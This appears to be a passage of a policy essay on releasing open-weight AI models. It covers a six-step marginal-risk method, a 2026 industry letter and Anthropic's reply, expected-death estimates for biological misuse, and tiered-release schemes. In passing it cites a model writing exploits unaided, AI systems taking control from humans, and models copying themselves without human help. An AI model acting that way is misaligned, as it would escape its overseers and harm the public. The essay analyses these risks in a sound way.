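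If the notes appear only in the instruction-tuning data, the base model was not trained on them and is the safe version to publish. A better option than publishing either version is for the hospital group to tune someone else's published model on the notes, run it on its own machines and keep the result private. Kapoor and colleagues list this ability to adapt a model locally, using sensitive data, as a distinctive property of open-weight models.

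### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

The example shows which assumptions matter, but not what the true numbers are. Kapoor and colleagues' method for estimating marginal risk is a way of looking for them. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
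3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first step gives the groups and their sizes, and the next three give the baseline and the change from it. The fifth allows for q and L falling as defences improve.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it to be low in early 2024 for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals using open models successfully. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could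 then use the adapted model on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

The two verdicts differ because they rest on different assumptions about derivatives, hardware and defence. The questions "Are open models dangerous?" and "Is instruction following dangerous?" are therefore too broad. A developer might find that tuning adds little to one kind of misuse and a great deal to another.

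The conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly, but this counts partly in the method's favour because Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind it. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 both assumptions were in doubt. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and written working attacks without human guidance. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could later turn published patches into attacks cheaply.

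A more basic objection concerns the burden of proof. If an analyst treats missing evidence as a sign of low risk, a dangerous model may be public before the evidence arrives, and nobody can recall it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against reading the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so they do not offer it as a complete rule for release.

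### The dispute of July 2026

The disagreement over open weights became public in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model performed close to the American frontier, which prompted an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

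The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their case for openness depends on two other assumptions. The first is that attackers already use advanced AI, so another release adds little harm. The second is that defenders gain at least as much as attackers, because many teams can search for flaws and fix them. They add that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't see, so some harm remains even without a release.

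If both assumptions hold, the letter supports publishing instruction-tuned models. Defenders need a model that works immediately, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in. But the letter argues against prohibiting open weights as a category, which is easier to defend than the claim that a particular model should be public. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on other companies' models, so they benefit from free weights.

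Dario Amodei replied three days later in a statement on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and on large-scale copying of American models through their outputs.

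He disagrees with the signatories mainly about how much defenders can prevent. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, whereas developing and delivering a defence takes years at best. In the terms of the example, L is enormous and defenders prevent very little of it. On that assumption, the risk can outweigh large economic benefits even if q is small, and releasing only the base model is not very reassuring if a few capable people can tune it.

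The strongest objection to this argument is that defence against a virus can begin before anyone makes it. The 2025 forum post argues that strict screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from amateurs helped by AI, though not the later risk from models that can advance weapons research. Such screening works regardless of which model an attacker used. However, the post also notes that these measures were not in place. A developer deciding today has to judge by the defences that exist.

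The investor David Sacks objects to Amodei's proposal to let tests settle the matter. In August he compared a testing agency to a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports his view that models would queue for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints. The objection about China relies on the earlier assumption about equal models, since holding back an American model prevents little harm if an untested Chinese model of the same strength is available. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

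The second objection is that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but not safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A test requirement therefore needs a rule for uncertain results. If uncertainty blocks release, few strong models will be published, but otherwise the tests will stop only the most obvious dangers.

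### Accepting deaths now to reduce a later risk

Under pessimistic assumptions, the 2025 forum post estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping such models closed and well guarded. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate depends on the chance being about three times higher or on some pandemics being much worse. One commenter calculated that 100,000 deaths a year would add about 4% to the long-run average of epidemic deaths, and had little idea whether that was too low or too high.

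On these figures alone, the writer would oppose release, doubting that the economic benefits could make up for the deaths. But the writer also assumes roughly a 30% chance that advanced AI systems will take control from humans, and perhaps 20% expected fatalities from this and other sources. Open weights might reduce that risk by letting outside researchers study and retrain strong models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

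A rough calculation shows how heavily the conclusion depends on the later risk. With 8.2 billion people, 20% expected fatalities means about 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered that total by about 0.006%. Open releases could just as easily raise the total by the same amount, for instance by helping outsiders build more powerful systems, a possibility the writer mentions. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the conclusion rests on a judgment about their direction.

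The post is more cautious than this arithmetic might suggest. It does not advocate such releases and calls them a unilateral and aggressive act for a company. Its judgment would change once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or could survive and copy themselves without human help.

If the benefit of open weights comes mainly from safety research, it is not obviously a reason to release the instruction-tuned model. Researchers can tune a base model and study its internals, so releasing only the base weights would provide part of the benefit and add less harm, as long as compliant copies did not spread. Research on refusals or on the developer's own tuning would still need the finished model. The writer acknowledges that open weights would be much less beneficial if companies gave safety researchers better access by other means.

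### Tiered release

Proposals for tiered release try to provide that access without publishing everything at once. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose making a model more open the safer it is shown to be. Most models could still be public. For a frontier model above a risk threshold, credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules, as they do with sensitive biomedical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

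Thinking Machines gives access in stages, each with its own group and purpose. Defenders use the model early to find and repair weaknesses, and can later fine-tune it for defence. Vetted safety researchers get access to its internals. The public gets a monitored service, which lets the developer learn how people try to misuse the model before removing the controls.

These proposals assume that the developer can keep control until the last stage. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA release, in March 2023, to show how hard it is to enforce restrictions on who may have a model's weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 approved researchers each independently have a 1% chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Restricted downloads are therefore reasonable for a model that would do limited harm if its weights leaked.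 For a more dangerous model, a sandbox or a hosted service is safer because the weights never leave the developer.

Tiers also cost money to run, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, and they may permanently leave most of the world without the strongest models. That would be a serious loss if only a few uses were dangerous. Restricting access would also achieve little if a competitor published an equally strong model.

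The Manhattan Institute proposal tries to make openness more predictable. It would protect American companies from competition law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal depends on models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not too revealing of trade secrets. The Institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model on time.

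A developer could put the two versions of a model in different tiers, publishing the base weights and offering the instruction-tuned version only as a monitored service. Ordinary users would get a working assistant, and outside researchers would get weights to study. Legitimate users would also have less reason to make and share their own tuned copies, which might slow the spread of compliant ones. But a company that needs to keep its data on its own machines could not use the service and would have to tune the base model itself. If it published the tuned model, the case would match the example in which the base-only release adds 1.25.
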